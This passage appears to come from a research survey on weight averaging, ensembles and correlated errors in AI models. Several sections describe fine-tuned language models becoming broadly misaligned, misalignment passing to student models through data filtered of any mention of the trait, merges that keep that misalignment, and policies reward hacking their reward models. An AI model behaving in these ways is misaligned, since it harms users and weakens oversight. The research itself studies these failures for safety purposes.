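The last three columns come from an experiment on attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text. For each fine-tuned model, the researchers copied the output of each of 368 heads into the base model and ranked the heads by how far this moved the base model's activations towards the fine-tuned model's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models, which would almost never happen if the rankings were unrelated. Replacing each model's top five heads with their base-model versions reduced misalignment much more than replacing random heads from the same layers.

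The shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Haseeb and Tahir measured how strongly each model preferred a fixed harmful answer to a fixed harmless one. They then transplanted the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model into another. On average, the transplanted outputs had 59% to 119% of the effect of the receiving model's own heads.

Similar rates and shared heads do not establish that the models fail on the same prompts. The paper gives the three models' preferences on each of nine test prompts, and these correlate at 0.81 to 0.94 between models. But some of the harmful answers may already have been more likely than others under the base model, which would produce a high correlation without any shared effect of fine-tuning. All three runs also used the same seed, and the researchers say they have not established whether the same heads would matter in independent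 runs.

### Subliminal learning

Models that share a base can also pass on traits through data that seem unrelated to those traits. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misalignment passed from teacher to student through numbers, code and written reasoning, even after the researchers filtered out data that referred to the trait. They did not observe the effect when teacher and student had different base models.

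A simplified calculation shows why the shared start matters. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + δ the teacher's weights. If δ is small, the teacher's output on an input x differs from the base model's by about g · δ, where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The student starts at θ₀ and takes a small step to bring its output closer to the teacher's. With squared error, the step is proportional to (g · δ)g, and its component in the direction of δ is proportional to

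(g · δ)² ≥ 0

The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about, and usually moves it partly in the same direction as that change. This guarantee does not hold for a student with different starting weights, because its gradient is different. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind.

Askin and colleagues found that misalignment passes from teacher to student even when the student generates all the training text and the teacher only assigns each token a probability. In their experiments, where teacher and student started from the same model, the choice of data affected how much misalignment the student inherited, and the teacher mainly determined the tasks and topics where the misalignment appeared.

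Subliminal learning is evidence that similar weight changes have similar effects in models with a common base, an assumption that weight averaging also relies on. It is much weaker evidence that these models share an inductive bias towards misalignment, because the student becomes misaligned from a teacher that already was. Ordinary fine-tuning runs would each have to learn the broad rule from the training examples. Subliminal learning could still produce correlated errors if a developer trains every member on text from one flawed model with the same base, since all of them may inherit its flaw.

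### What happens when misaligned models are merged

Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, averaged the weights of two LoRA fine-tunes, one trained on bad medical advice and the other on risky financial advice, in different proportions. They did this for both Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, and compared the merged model's rate of broad misalignment with the average of the two fine-tunes' rates, weighted in the same proportions. When the second fine-tune's share was between 10% and 60%, the merged model's rate was 83% to 96% of that average. With equal weights, the figures were 95% for Qwen and 92% for Llama. Averaging therefore removed little of the misalignment, even though the fine-tunes had learned from different harmful data.

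When the second model had instead been fine-tuned on a harmless task, at most 1% of the broad misalignment remained in an equal merge. This matches the results for planted rules in BERT, where averaging kept a rule that both models had learned and weakened a rule that only one had learned. It also suggests that averaging could work well against emergent misalignment if only a few of the averaged models had it.

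However, a developer who tests a merged model with only general questions might miss the harm that remains. When the harmless model made up 40% of the merge, the Qwen model trained on medical advice kept only 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its harmful behavior on medical questions.

These figures are rates, so they do not show whether the original models and the merged model failed on the same prompts. Zhou and Rodolà did not test ensembles, and their models differed in training data as well as seed.

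### How much the seed changes

Results for individual seeds are scarce. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* uses one seed per fine-tune, and *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) generally uses three but reports their mean. The most useful figures come from Schreiber and Goldstein, who fine-tuned open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on secure and insecure code and compared the resulting alignment scores on a ten-point scale.

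Among the eleven models with results for two seeds, insecure code caused significant misalignment with both seeds in two models, with only one seed in three, and with neither in six. These categories exaggerate the role of chance, because a small difference can move a result across the threshold for significance. In Llama-3.1-70B, for example, alignment dropped by 0.99 points with one seed, just short of significance, and by 2.06 with the other.

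About 84% of the variance in the effect was between base models, and the rest was between seeds or due to measurement noise. Without DeepSeek-V3.1, which had by far the largest effect, the share was still about 72%. But these models differ in size, developer and safety training, so the figure is not comparable to the share of variance that Yang and Park attributed to the pretraining seed. It also describes average scores, not whether the models make errors on the same prompts.

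Apparently no one has published an experiment that averages emergently misaligned models differing only in their fine-tuning seed, or that measures how often such models fail on the same prompts. For a base like DeepSeek-V3.1, where alignment fell by 3.06 points with one seed and 4.42 with the other, the merging results suggest that an average would remain misaligned. The outcome is harder to predict for Qwen3-30B-Base, where the drops were 0.34 and 1.00. Averaging might dilute the worse run's misalignment, but perhaps less than averaging with a harmless model would, because the other run was also trained on insecure code.

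## Experiments that vary how differently the members are trained

Members that share a checkpoint, a dataset and a training recipe also share many of their errors. Training them more differently could reduce this overlap. Researchers have varied the training settings, architecture, objective, data and pretraining seed, and some of these changes reduce shared errors a lot. But the most effective changes make the members too different for weight averaging.

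### Error inconsistency

In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) compared 82 image classifiers by pairing one base model, a standard network called ResNet-50, with each of the others. For each pair, they measured **error inconsistency**, the fraction of test images that exactly one of the two models classifies correctly.

In the simplest pair, both models were ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, and they differed only in their random starting weights. Their accuracies were 76.5% and 76.2%, and their error inconsistency was 8.5%. These three numbers determine the rest:

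| | Second model right (%) | Second model wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 72.1 | 4.4 |
| First model wrong | 4.1 | 19.4 |

An ensemble of the two models can gain on the 8.5% of images where only one is right, if that model is the more confident one. It has little chance of being right on the 19.4% that both get wrong. This ensemble scored 77.3%, 0.8 points above the base model.

The most different partner was ALIGN, a Google model that learned from captioned images. The researchers used it "zero-shot", meaning that it wasn't trained on ImageNet labels and instead picked the class name that best matched each image. Its accuracy was 75.5%, about the same as the second ResNet-50's. But its error inconsistency with the base model was 23.0%, and both models were wrong on only 12.5% of images. The ensemble's accuracy was 83.4%, almost 7 points higher than that of the better single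 model.

The two models' errors are correlated, although Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues describe the errors of such pairs as uncorrelated. The correlation is about 0.37, compared with 0.76 for the two ResNet-50 networks. If the errors were independent, both models would be wrong on 5.8% of images at these accuracies, less than half the actual rate.

The ensemble with ALIGN was also better at choosing the right answer when only one of its models had it. Assuming that an ensemble is always right when both models are right and always wrong when both are wrong, the accuracies imply that it chose correctly in about 61% of these cases for the two ResNet-50 networks and 82% for ResNet-50 and ALIGN. The researchers attribute this difference to specialization. When they paired ResNet-50 with CLIP, another model that learned from captions, each model tended to be the more confident of the two on the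 images that only it got right. CLIP was better at human-made objects, and ResNet-50 was better at animals and other natural subjects. Two ResNet-50 networks with different starting weights showed hardly any such pattern.

### Which training differences matter most

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues sorted the partner models by how their training differed from the base model's. In their main analysis, they used only models with accuracies between 74% and 78%, so that differences in accuracy would not distort the comparison.

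| Main difference from the base model | Models | Error inconsistency (%) | Ensemble accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 1 | 8.5 | 77.3 |
| Training settings | 26 | 8.5 to 11.3 | 76.7 to 77.5 |
| Architecture | 17 | 10.3 to 14.7 | 77.5 to 79.7 |
| Training objective | 2 | 12.5 to 12.8 | 77.9 to 78.4 |
| Dataset | 4 | 12.5 to 23.0 | 79.7 to 83.4 |

Error inconsistency tends to rise down the table, but the categories overlap, and both models with a different objective fall within the range for models with a different architecture. Models with a new objective often have a new architecture too, and the three models with the highest error inconsistency, ALIGN and two versions of CLIP, differ from ResNet-50 in both data and objective. The fourth model in the bottom row was trained on a larger set of labelled images with an ordinary objective, and its error inconsistency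 was only 12.5%, so the experiment gives little evidence that new data alone would have a large effect.

Even a small amount of shared training may make the errors of differently trained models overlap more. The researchers also tested ALIGN with a final layer fitted to ImageNet labels, which raised its accuracy to 84.7%. The base model shared about half of the zero-shot version's errors and 72% of the fitted version's. The higher accuracy probably explains part of this increase, because a larger share of the images that a better model still gets wrong are hard for every model or have a wrong label.

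Training differences also helped with images that both models got wrong. An ensemble of two ResNet-50 networks gave the right answer on 94 of 7,154 such images, or 1.3%. The rate was 3.0% for a pair with different architectures and 6.8% for a pair trained on different datasets. These corrections were uncommon even in the most diverse pair, and most of the improvement came from the models sharing fewer errors. Lin and colleagues found the same kind of correction when they averaged a pretrained model with its fine-tuned version.

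Even the models in the top row started from different random weights, so they resemble models pretrained with different seeds more than fine-tuning runs from one checkpoint. The study did not include members of a typical weight average, which would probably have lower error inconsistency than any pair in the table. The test images were ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the order might be different on unfamiliar inputs.

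### Averaging one run or many

Ramé and colleagues studied models that do share a pretrained checkpoint, and tested them on an unfamiliar style of image. They measured diversity with the ratio-error, which divides the number of inputs that exactly one model gets wrong by the number that both get wrong:

ratio-error = N(one wrong) / N(both wrong)

By this measure, the two ResNet-50 networks in the previous study score 8.5/19.4, or 0.44, and ResNet-50 and ALIGN score 1.8.

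An experiment on OfficeHome, again with art as the unfamiliar style, compared sets of weights from different points in one run with sets from separate runs. The sets from separate runs had higher ratio-errors. The more diverse the models were, the more the accuracy of their weight average exceeded their mean individual accuracy, and this relation grew steeper as the number of models rose from two to nine. The theory predicts this steepening because the covariance term matters more with more members.

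They then collected 60 sets of weights from a single good run and 60 from separate runs, and added each group to its own average in order of accuracy on held-out data from the training styles. The two averages started at about the same accuracy and both improved as sets were added, but the average of separate runs gradually became the more accurate one.

The gain was much smaller across the five datasets of DomainBed than on the art images:

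| Weights averaged | Accuracy on art (%) | Mean accuracy on five datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (one selected run) | 62.9 | 64.6 |
| Many points in one selected run | 65.0 | 66.6 |
| 20 runs | 67.3 | 66.8 |
| 60 runs | 67.7 | 67.1 |

On the five datasets, most of the benefit came from averaging within one run, which suggests that much of the error that averaging can remove was noise from the last stages of training. The researchers had selected that run from 20, so it had an advantage over a typical run.

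Bad runs explain part of the small difference. On TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from camera traps, the weight average of 20 runs scored 48.9%, while the average within one run scored 49.9%. When the researchers used a greedy procedure to leave out harmful runs, the score of the 20-run average rose to 50.5%. Ordinary held-out data were enough to identify the harmful runs here, but the same check would miss a run that behaves badly only on unfamiliar inputs.

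Varying the training objective also helped. The researchers trained some runs with Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, and others with Coral, which encourages a network to produce similar internal features across styles. Averages of 20 runs trained with a single objective scored between 67.3% and 67.8% on art, while an average of 20 runs that mixed all three objectives scored 68.4%. With 60 runs, the mix reached 69.1%. These gains are modest, but they show that models trained with different objectives can sometimes be close enough to merge.

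### The conflict between diversity and mergeability

An ensemble can benefit from almost any kind of diversity among its members, but a weight average can do so only while the members remain mergeable. In the theory, this is the trade-off between the covariance and locality terms.

Ramé and colleagues showed the trade-off by varying the learning rate. When two runs had learning rates that were further apart, their ratio-error was higher, but their weight average fell further behind the ensemble. The successful averages used learning rates that differed by at most a factor of five. In the earlier OfficeHome comparison, where very different settings ruined the weight average, the learning rates spanned a factor of about 30, and batch size and weight decay also varied more widely.

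The two methods also differed in accuracy when the final layer started from different values in each run, and adding runs did not close the gap. With 60 runs, the ensemble reached 68.5% and the weight average 65.9%. The best comparable weight average, with a shared starting layer, reached 67.7%. Keeping the models mergeable here lowered accuracy by almost a point compared with an ensemble that could use the extra diversity.

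Developers can reduce the problem by first training the final layer alone, the step that largely removed the clusters among the BERT runs. Starting every run from one such layer raised the 60-run average on the five datasets from 67.1% to 68.0%. But this works by making the runs more alike, so it cannot add the kind of diversity that a new checkpoint would.

Members from different pretraining runs are beyond this limit, which is why soups of such models scored near random in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. Ensembles of the same kind of models worked well. The researchers pretrained models with 300 million parameters on the same 200 million tokens, using different seeds for the starting weights and data order. An ensemble of three had a lower loss than they estimated a single model of unlimited size would reach with their best single-model recipe. Varying only the starting weights,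 or only the data order, gave most of the benefit.

A developer can keep some of this diversity without running every member. The same study trained a single new model on the original data together with text generated by an ensemble of eight models. The new model was the size of one member but kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement in loss. This method, called distillation, does not require the members to share a basin. However, it copies the ensemble's outputs, so it will probably also copy any error that most members share. As a compromise, Ramé and colleagues suggest averaging the weights of compatible models within several groups and then combining the resulting models in an ensemble. The compute needed to run the ensemble then depends on the number of groups rather than the number of training runs.

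Models trained from a shared checkpoint can still be diverse enough for ensembling to help. In the continued-pretraining experiment, the researchers trained eight copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the same mathematical text. One copy scored 35.8% on a group of mathematics tests, an ensemble of two scored 38.8%, four scored 40.4%, and eight scored 40.6%. Most of the gain came from the first four members, which is typical when members have correlated errors. Merging such copies into soups lost nothing in this study.

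### New pretraining seeds against new fine-tuning seeds

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) directly compared the two kinds of seed in reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people would probably like them. Developers use these scores to choose among answers or to train the language model by reinforcement learning. Both uses tend to produce answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. Reward models therefore need to work on answers unlike those they trained on.

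The researchers pretrained T5, a Google language model, with five seeds at each of three sizes. They then fine-tuned each checkpoint with five seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size. On ordinary test data, the models for each task and size had nearly the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points.

They differed much more on selected answers. In one test, a reward model chose the best of 64 summaries of a Reddit post, and other reward models scored its choice. For the largest models (3 billion parameters), the average score was 2.88 from the model that made the choice, 2.63 from models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, and 2.35 from models fine-tuned from a different one. A model is expected to overrate its own choice somewhat, because it picks the summary it scores highest. But models from the same checkpoint shared about half of the excess over the different-checkpoint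 score, which is fairly direct evidence that a checkpoint can give its fine-tuned models common errors.

Next, the researchers built ensembles of five reward models that averaged their members' scores. A larger reward model judged how often the selected summary was better than a summary from the original language model:

| Parameters in each reward model | One reward model (%) | Five fine-tuning seeds (%) | Five pretraining seeds (%) |
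|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |

Ensembles with different pretraining seeds did best at every size. But ensembles that shared a checkpoint still achieved about 40% of the same improvement, and between 50% and 70% on another task, choosing helpful replies in a conversation. Varying only the fine-tuning seed therefore made the members' errors independent enough for the ensemble to help.

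The judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their mistakes. Ensembles of both kinds still beat single reward models when the judge was PaLM 2, a language model without that training. The advantage of new pretraining seeds was statistically significant for summaries but not for helpful replies. On a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, both kinds of ensemble helped only slightly.

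#### Errors that every reward model made

The researchers trained language models against single reward models and against ensembles, then looked for unusual patterns in the language models' answers. Some errors remained even with ensembles that used five different pretraining seeds.

- On the helpfulness task, the share of replies in the form of a list rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of replies in the preference data had this form.
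- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the longest passages they copied from the post also doubled.
- On the factual task, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which leaves less to get wrong.

All the reward models in each ensemble rewarded the habit, so averaging their scores did not prevent it. The preference data may explain part of this. For example, people had slightly preferred longer summaries, and training against the reward models greatly amplified that preference. Changing the pretraining seed leaves the preference data unchanged, so it cannot remove a proxy that every model learns from those data.

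Eisenstein and colleagues offer a more general explanation. Ensemble members often disagree near a decision boundary, where the right answer is uncertain. Far from the training data, they may all extend the same trend and become equally wrong. Reinforcement learning can push answers into that region, where agreement between reward models is weak evidence that the models are right.

### When forced diversity does harm

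Pushing members too hard to differ can also hurt an ensemble. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023), Abe, Buchanan and colleagues examined nearly 600 ensembles of neural networks. Methods that increased disagreement but somewhat worsened the members' own performance helped ensembles of small networks and hurt ensembles of large ones. Discouraging disagreement in large networks often did no harm.

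The results of Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues show how this can happen. They trained ResNet-50 networks with different amounts of dropout, and too much dropout makes a network less accurate:

| Dropout in the second model | Its accuracy (%) | Error inconsistency (%) | Images only it got right (%) | Ensemble accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 76.9 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 77.2 |
| 0.7 | 74.5 | 10.6 | 4.3 | 76.9 |

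The fourth column is calculated from the accuracies and the error inconsistency. Heavier dropout made the two models disagree more, but only because the second model failed on more images that the base model got right. It was not right on any more of the images that the base model got wrong. ALIGN was right on 11% of images where the base model was wrong. Error inconsistency counts both kinds of disagreement equally, so a high value can mean that the second model is useful or only that it is worse.

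A less accurate model can still help if it has learned something different. Combining ResNet-50 with a version of CLIP that was only 63% accurate gave better results than ResNet-50 alone. But diversity did not always make up for lower accuracy. The best single classifier in the study scored 90.2%, and combining it with ResNet-50 at equal weight reduced this to 89.0%, even though the two models disagreed on many images.

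Training the members together creates another problem. Suppose the right answer is 5 and two members both output 5. If one changes its output to 8 and the other to 2, the members become much more diverse by the usual measure, but the ensemble still outputs 5. On a new input, the two shifts may no longer cancel. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that joint training encourages this artificial diversity, which does not carry over well to data outside the training set.

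The case against forced diversity is strongest on familiar inputs. If two members are both right on 95 of 100 inputs and a developer makes them disagree on ten, at least five of the disagreements must be on inputs that both had answered correctly. On unfamiliar inputs, a shared proxy may make both members wrong on 70 of 100. All ten disagreements could then replace shared errors, and on yes-or-no questions one member would be right in each case. Forced diversity can therefore help more on unfamiliar inputs, but the disagreements may still fall on inputs that both members had answered correctly.

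The evidence on unfamiliar inputs is mixed. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues cite a study of skin conditions in which an ensemble with varied objectives and datasets did better out of distribution, and another in which training the members to give diverse predictions had the same effect. In Ramé and colleagues' experiments on art images, varied objectives helped, but extreme training settings made both the ensemble and the weight average less accurate. The objection therefore still applies out of distribution when a method makes members more diverse by making them worse, but it is weaker when the members solve the task in different, equally good ways.

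Members do not have to be the best possible single models, however. *Pre-training under infinite compute* found that large ensembles worked better when each member was trained with more passes through the data and weaker regularization (less pressure to keep the weights small) than was best for a single model. For the 300-million-parameter models, this lowered the estimated loss of an ensemble with unlimited members from 3.34 to 3.27. The researchers suggest that slightly overfitted members may learn more varied features.

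Forcing members to disagree on the training data is also a poor way to stop them from relying on the same proxy, because two members could use different rules and still agree on every training example. Training needs to push them to disagree on inputs where the possible rules give different answers. This usually requires unfamiliar examples, with or without labels, or some knowledge of what the proxy might be.

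### Whether pretraining seeds still add diversity at scale

Large models might converge on much the same solution whatever their pretraining seed, which would reduce the value of having several checkpoints. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel tested this in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025). They compared the next-token probabilities of models with different seeds at many stages of pretraining. The models first became more alike, then moved apart. After that, all but the smallest slowly became more alike again, and larger models did so faster. The models also agreed more on common words than on rare ones.

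This is a reason to expect larger models to differ less across pretraining seeds, at least on ordinary text. But models with similar average predictions can still behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. In Yang and Park's experiments with Pythia, for example, the larger models varied more across pretraining seeds than the smaller ones, though fine-tuning seeds may have contributed to the variation.

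The reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues also show little sign of convergence between checkpoints. The researchers recorded how often two reward models chose the same summary out of 64:

| Parameters in each reward model | Same pretraining seed (%) | Different pretraining seeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 59 | 30 |
| 770 million | 55 | 26 |
| 3 billion | 43 | 26 |

As model size increased, agreement between reward models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint fell, while agreement between checkpoints did not rise. Fine-tuning seeds therefore produced more of the variation in the largest models. This may partly explain a result from reinforcement learning on the summary task. With the weakest penalty for drifting away from the original language model, training against ensembles of 770-million-parameter reward models gave a final score of 1.56 with different fine-tuning seeds and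 2.04 with different pretraining seeds. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the scores were almost equal, at 2.36 and 2.37. Different pretraining seeds still had an advantage at that size when the reward models only had to choose among 64 summaries.

The amount of pretraining data may matter as much as the size of the model. *Pre-training under infinite compute* estimated the lowest loss its recipes could reach with 200 million tokens and unlimited model size. The estimate was 3.43 for a single model and 3.17 for an unlimited ensemble, so even very large models would differ enough for averaging to help. But the fitted curves for the two recipes approach nearly the same loss as the data grow. If they held up to a trillion tokens, the difference of 0.26 would shrink to roughly 0.04. This is a very long extrapolation, since the largest dataset in the experiment had 1.6 billion tokens. It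 also concerns only loss on familiar text, and models with similar loss there could still differ greatly in which proxy they follow.

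## Error correlation among released models

Researchers can also study shared errors without training anything, by comparing models that companies have already released. Two such models usually differ in weights, data and training recipe, so they should share fewer errors than two fine-tuning runs from one checkpoint, but they still share many. These comparisons are observational, and some of the overlap comes from the test questions rather than from the models.

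### Shared wrong answers in language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards with multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The Hugging Face leaderboard supplied answers from 349 open models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm leaderboard supplied answers from 71 open and proprietary models to 14,042 questions. For the third dataset, 20 models rated how well resumes fit job descriptions, and the researchers compared a quarter of the 1,800 ratings with their own.

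On the multiple-choice questions, they measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong:

agreement = N(both wrong, same answer) / N(both wrong)

This measure leaves out questions that either model gets right, so two models do not look similar just because both are accurate. If models chose among the wrong options at random, they would agree on 1/(k − 1) of the remaining questions with k options. That is a third on Helm, where every question has four options, and much lower on Hugging Face, where most have ten.

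| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.127 | 0.333 |
| Mean agreement | 0.423 | 0.60 |
| Pairs of models above chance (%) | 100 | 97.5 |
| Increase if both models come from the same company | 0.066 | 0.022 |
| Increase if both have the same architecture | 0.076 | no data |
| Increase if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 0.050 | 0.136 |

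The increases come from regressions that adjust for the other characteristics, and the last row sums the regression's accuracy terms. Errors were also correlated in the resume ratings, at about 0.65 for an average pair of models from different companies. The correlation was higher for pairs that agreed better with the human ratings. In these ratings, the effect of sharing a company was small and not statistically significant.

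"Same architecture" appears to mean that two models use the same type of network code, which groups Meta's Llama models with a DeepSeek model, for example. The increase for architecture is therefore not an estimate of the effect of sharing a checkpoint. Some of these pairs do share one, though, because many of the 349 models are community fine-tunes or merges of a few popular models.

Models from different companies can also have an undisclosed common origin. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

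### Why this matters for an ensemble of strong models

A developer would normally build an ensemble from strong models, and stronger models tend to make more similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found this pattern, using a measure that accounts for the probabilities models give to each answer.

Voting can pick the right answer even when only a minority of members choose it, provided the others split their votes among different wrong answers. Suppose two of five members answer a four-option question correctly. If the other three choose independently among the wrong options, the right answer wins 56% of the time, with ties broken at random. If the three sometimes all choose the same tempting option and otherwise choose independently, so that any two of them agree 60% of the time (the Helm average), the right answer wins only 33% of the time.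 If they agree 74% of the time, as the regression predicts for two models one standard deviation more accurate than average, it wins 22% of the time.

Strong members also make fewer errors, so an ensemble of them can still be the best choice. Kim and colleagues found this in a simulated job market. Employers who used the latest models hired the best applicants more often than employers who chose among the 20 models at random, even though the latest models' errors were more correlated.

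### Families of vision-language models

In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) studied 17 models that answer questions about images, from eight families such as Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, the correlation between two models' accuracy on individual questions averaged 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. The difference was similar on two other benchmarks.

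Bugaud summarizes the correlations with the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent patterns of error the models have. It uses the eigenvalues λ of the matrix of correlations between the M models. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the variation in the models' results follows one pattern that is uncorrelated with the others:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + … + λ_M)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_M²)

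If the models' errors are uncorrelated, every eigenvalue is 1 and the ratio is M. If the models all fail on exactly the same questions, one eigenvalue is M, the rest are 0, and the ratio is 1. The ratio was 2.86 for the 17 models on VQAv2, and a single pattern accounted for 58% of the variation.

Bugaud concludes that the 17 models are worth fewer than three independent voters, but this is probably too generous. For a correlation matrix, the participation ratio works out as

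M / (1 + (M − 1) × mean of r²)

where r is the correlation between two models. The effective number of members that determines the variance of an average has r in place of r². With the reported correlations, r averages about 0.55, so the 17 models are worth only about 1.7 independent ones by that measure. Even if all 17 came from different families, with correlations of 0.53, the figure would be 1.8. Most of the redundancy therefore comes from errors that the families have in common.

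#### When a family misleads the vote

On 2.5% of the VQAv2 questions, the most accurate single model was right but a vote weighted by accuracy was wrong. Bugaud attributes this to correlated errors within model families, especially Qwen2.5-VL, which had five of the 17 votes. As a remedy, the models in each family first vote among themselves, and the family then casts one vote weighted by its accuracy. This method scored 26% on those questions, and 18% and 24% on the equivalent questions in the other two benchmarks.

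These gains are less impressive than they look, because the original vote scores zero on these questions by definition and no other rule could do worse. Family voting also lost 1.5 points on the much larger group of questions where the best model and the original vote were both right, and its overall accuracy was slightly lower than the original vote's (86.57% against 86.70%). Even with one vote per family, most of the misleading questions were still answered incorrectly, which suggests that several families often favored the same wrong answer.

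Ordinary voting still helped on some benchmarks despite the correlations. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in images, the weighted vote scored 85.9%, three points above the best single model. It was 0.4 points above the best model on VQAv2 and 0.2 points below it on the third benchmark.

### Estimates with a common bias

Fortuna and Bertalanič, who found that averaging one model's rough numerical estimates barely reduced the error, measured each answer's signed log error,

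e = log₁₀(estimate / correct value)

which is +1 for an estimate ten times too high and −1 for one ten times too low. Across ten models, the correlation between the errors of repeated answers from the same model ranged from 0.70 to 0.95. These figures are correlations within one model, not between released models.

One question asked how long a line the people of Australia would form if they joined hands. The reference answer was 45.7 million meters. Five answers from Qwen2.5-7B were 2.5, 2.5, 3, 4 and 25 million meters. Their geometric mean, which averages the log errors, is about 4.5 million, roughly ten times too low. Four of the five answers were about ten times smaller than the product the model had calculated in its explanation. Averaging kept this common mistake and lost most of the benefit of the one answer that avoided it.

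Answers from different models were less alike. Across pairs of models, the correlation between their average errors on each question averaged 0.63, ranging from 0.46 for Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B to 0.77 for two sizes of Qwen3. A team of five models from different developers had an average error 26% lower than its typical member's, and it also beat its best member. Yet all ten models erred in the same direction on 31.5% of questions, compared with about 0.2% expected if each were independently as likely to err one way as the other.

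The advantage over the best member did not extend to mathematics and knowledge questions, where the same five models' vote scored 7.8 points above their average member but 2.5 points below the strongest.

### What observed agreement cannot show

As in the earlier voting example, hard questions alone can make errors correlate. If every model gets 80% of a hard fifth of the questions wrong and 5% of the rest, and models otherwise err independently, the correlation between any two models' errors is

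variance of the error rate across questions / [mean error rate × (1 − mean error rate)] = 0.09 / 0.16 ≈ 0.56

This is slightly higher than the correlation across families in Bugaud's study, although the imaginary models share no data, ancestry or faulty rule. A correlation of this size is therefore not by itself evidence that models have learned the same proxy.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average over 568 forecasting questions. Some of this correlation may be unavoidable, because models that make similar reasonable forecasts all err when an unlikely event happens. For example, two forecasters who gave every coin toss a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors.

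Wrong answers in the answer key make models look wrong together when they are right. They can also make strong models look more alike than weak ones. Suppose that 3% of four-option questions have the wrong answer in the key and that models otherwise err independently, choosing evenly among the wrong options. Two models that know the true answer 60% of the time would agree on 36% of the questions where the key marks both wrong. Two that know it 93% of the time would agree on 83%. The higher agreement among more accurate models on the leaderboards could therefore be partly an artifact of errors in the key, though this calculation does not show how much of it is.

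The evidence on how much bad labels matter is mixed. Fortuna and Bertalanič removed the 27% of estimation questions where the models' median answer was more than three orders of magnitude from the reference, and the correlation between models fell from 0.63 to 0.41. But this filter also removes questions where the reference is right and most models are badly wrong, so 0.41 may be too low. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) audited the answer key and flagged 5.5% of its entries as possible errors. Removing those entries changed the models' average error by only 5.3%, so the study concluded that bad labels were not the main cause.

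Even with a correct key, the chance baseline can be too low because some wrong options are more tempting than others and models may favor certain positions in the list. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares two models with a baseline built from their error rates and from how often other models choose the same wrong answer to each question. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) rejects the flat one-third baseline because of position preferences. It also gives an example where the key listed B and all four models answered D, which could reflect a shared misconception or a flawed question.

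Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, as they might if several models lacked the same knowledge or followed the same proxy. Across 24 models, the largest such pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. After Ali corrected for this, only a marginal excess remained, linked to that model and to two pairs of near-duplicate models. This is some evidence against widespread shared proxies, but the benchmark, unlike HANS, was not built to separate competing rules.

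The effects of the models' own characteristics are also hard to separate. Accurate models may be larger and newer, train on more of the same text, or learn from another company's model. Kim and colleagues could adjust for company and, on Hugging Face, for architecture and size, but not for overlap in training data or for ancestry that companies do not disclose.

### What follows for members that share a checkpoint

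Despite these problems, the results tentatively suggest that the errors of an averaged model's members usually correlate at least as strongly as those of unrelated models on comparable questions. Whatever makes unrelated models fail together, such as hard questions or common misconceptions in their training text, should affect members fine-tuned from one checkpoint too. These members also share pretrained weights and usually fine-tuning data. This inference fits the controlled experiments, where models that differed only in their starting weights shared more errors than models trained on different data.

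In the estimation study that audited its answer key, the correlation between the errors of two single answers was 0.59 if they came from different models and 0.91 if they came from the same model. Fine-tuning runs from one checkpoint share more than different models do, but less than repeated answers from one set of weights, so their error correlation would probably fall between these values. Even a very large ensemble of such runs would then be equivalent to only 1.1 to 1.7 independent members on such questions. However, the study found no clear difference in error correlation between models of the same family and other pairs of different models, so models from one family are a poor proxy for runs from one checkpoint.

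As with the BERT runs, members with similar scores on one benchmark can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Bugaud's collection includes three fine-tunes of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model. All three scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on VQAv2, but on TextVQA the two trained with LoRA scored over 82% and the third scored 67%. Because the training methods also differed, the third model's low score is not an example of a rare bad seed.

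## Rare failures found by retraining many times

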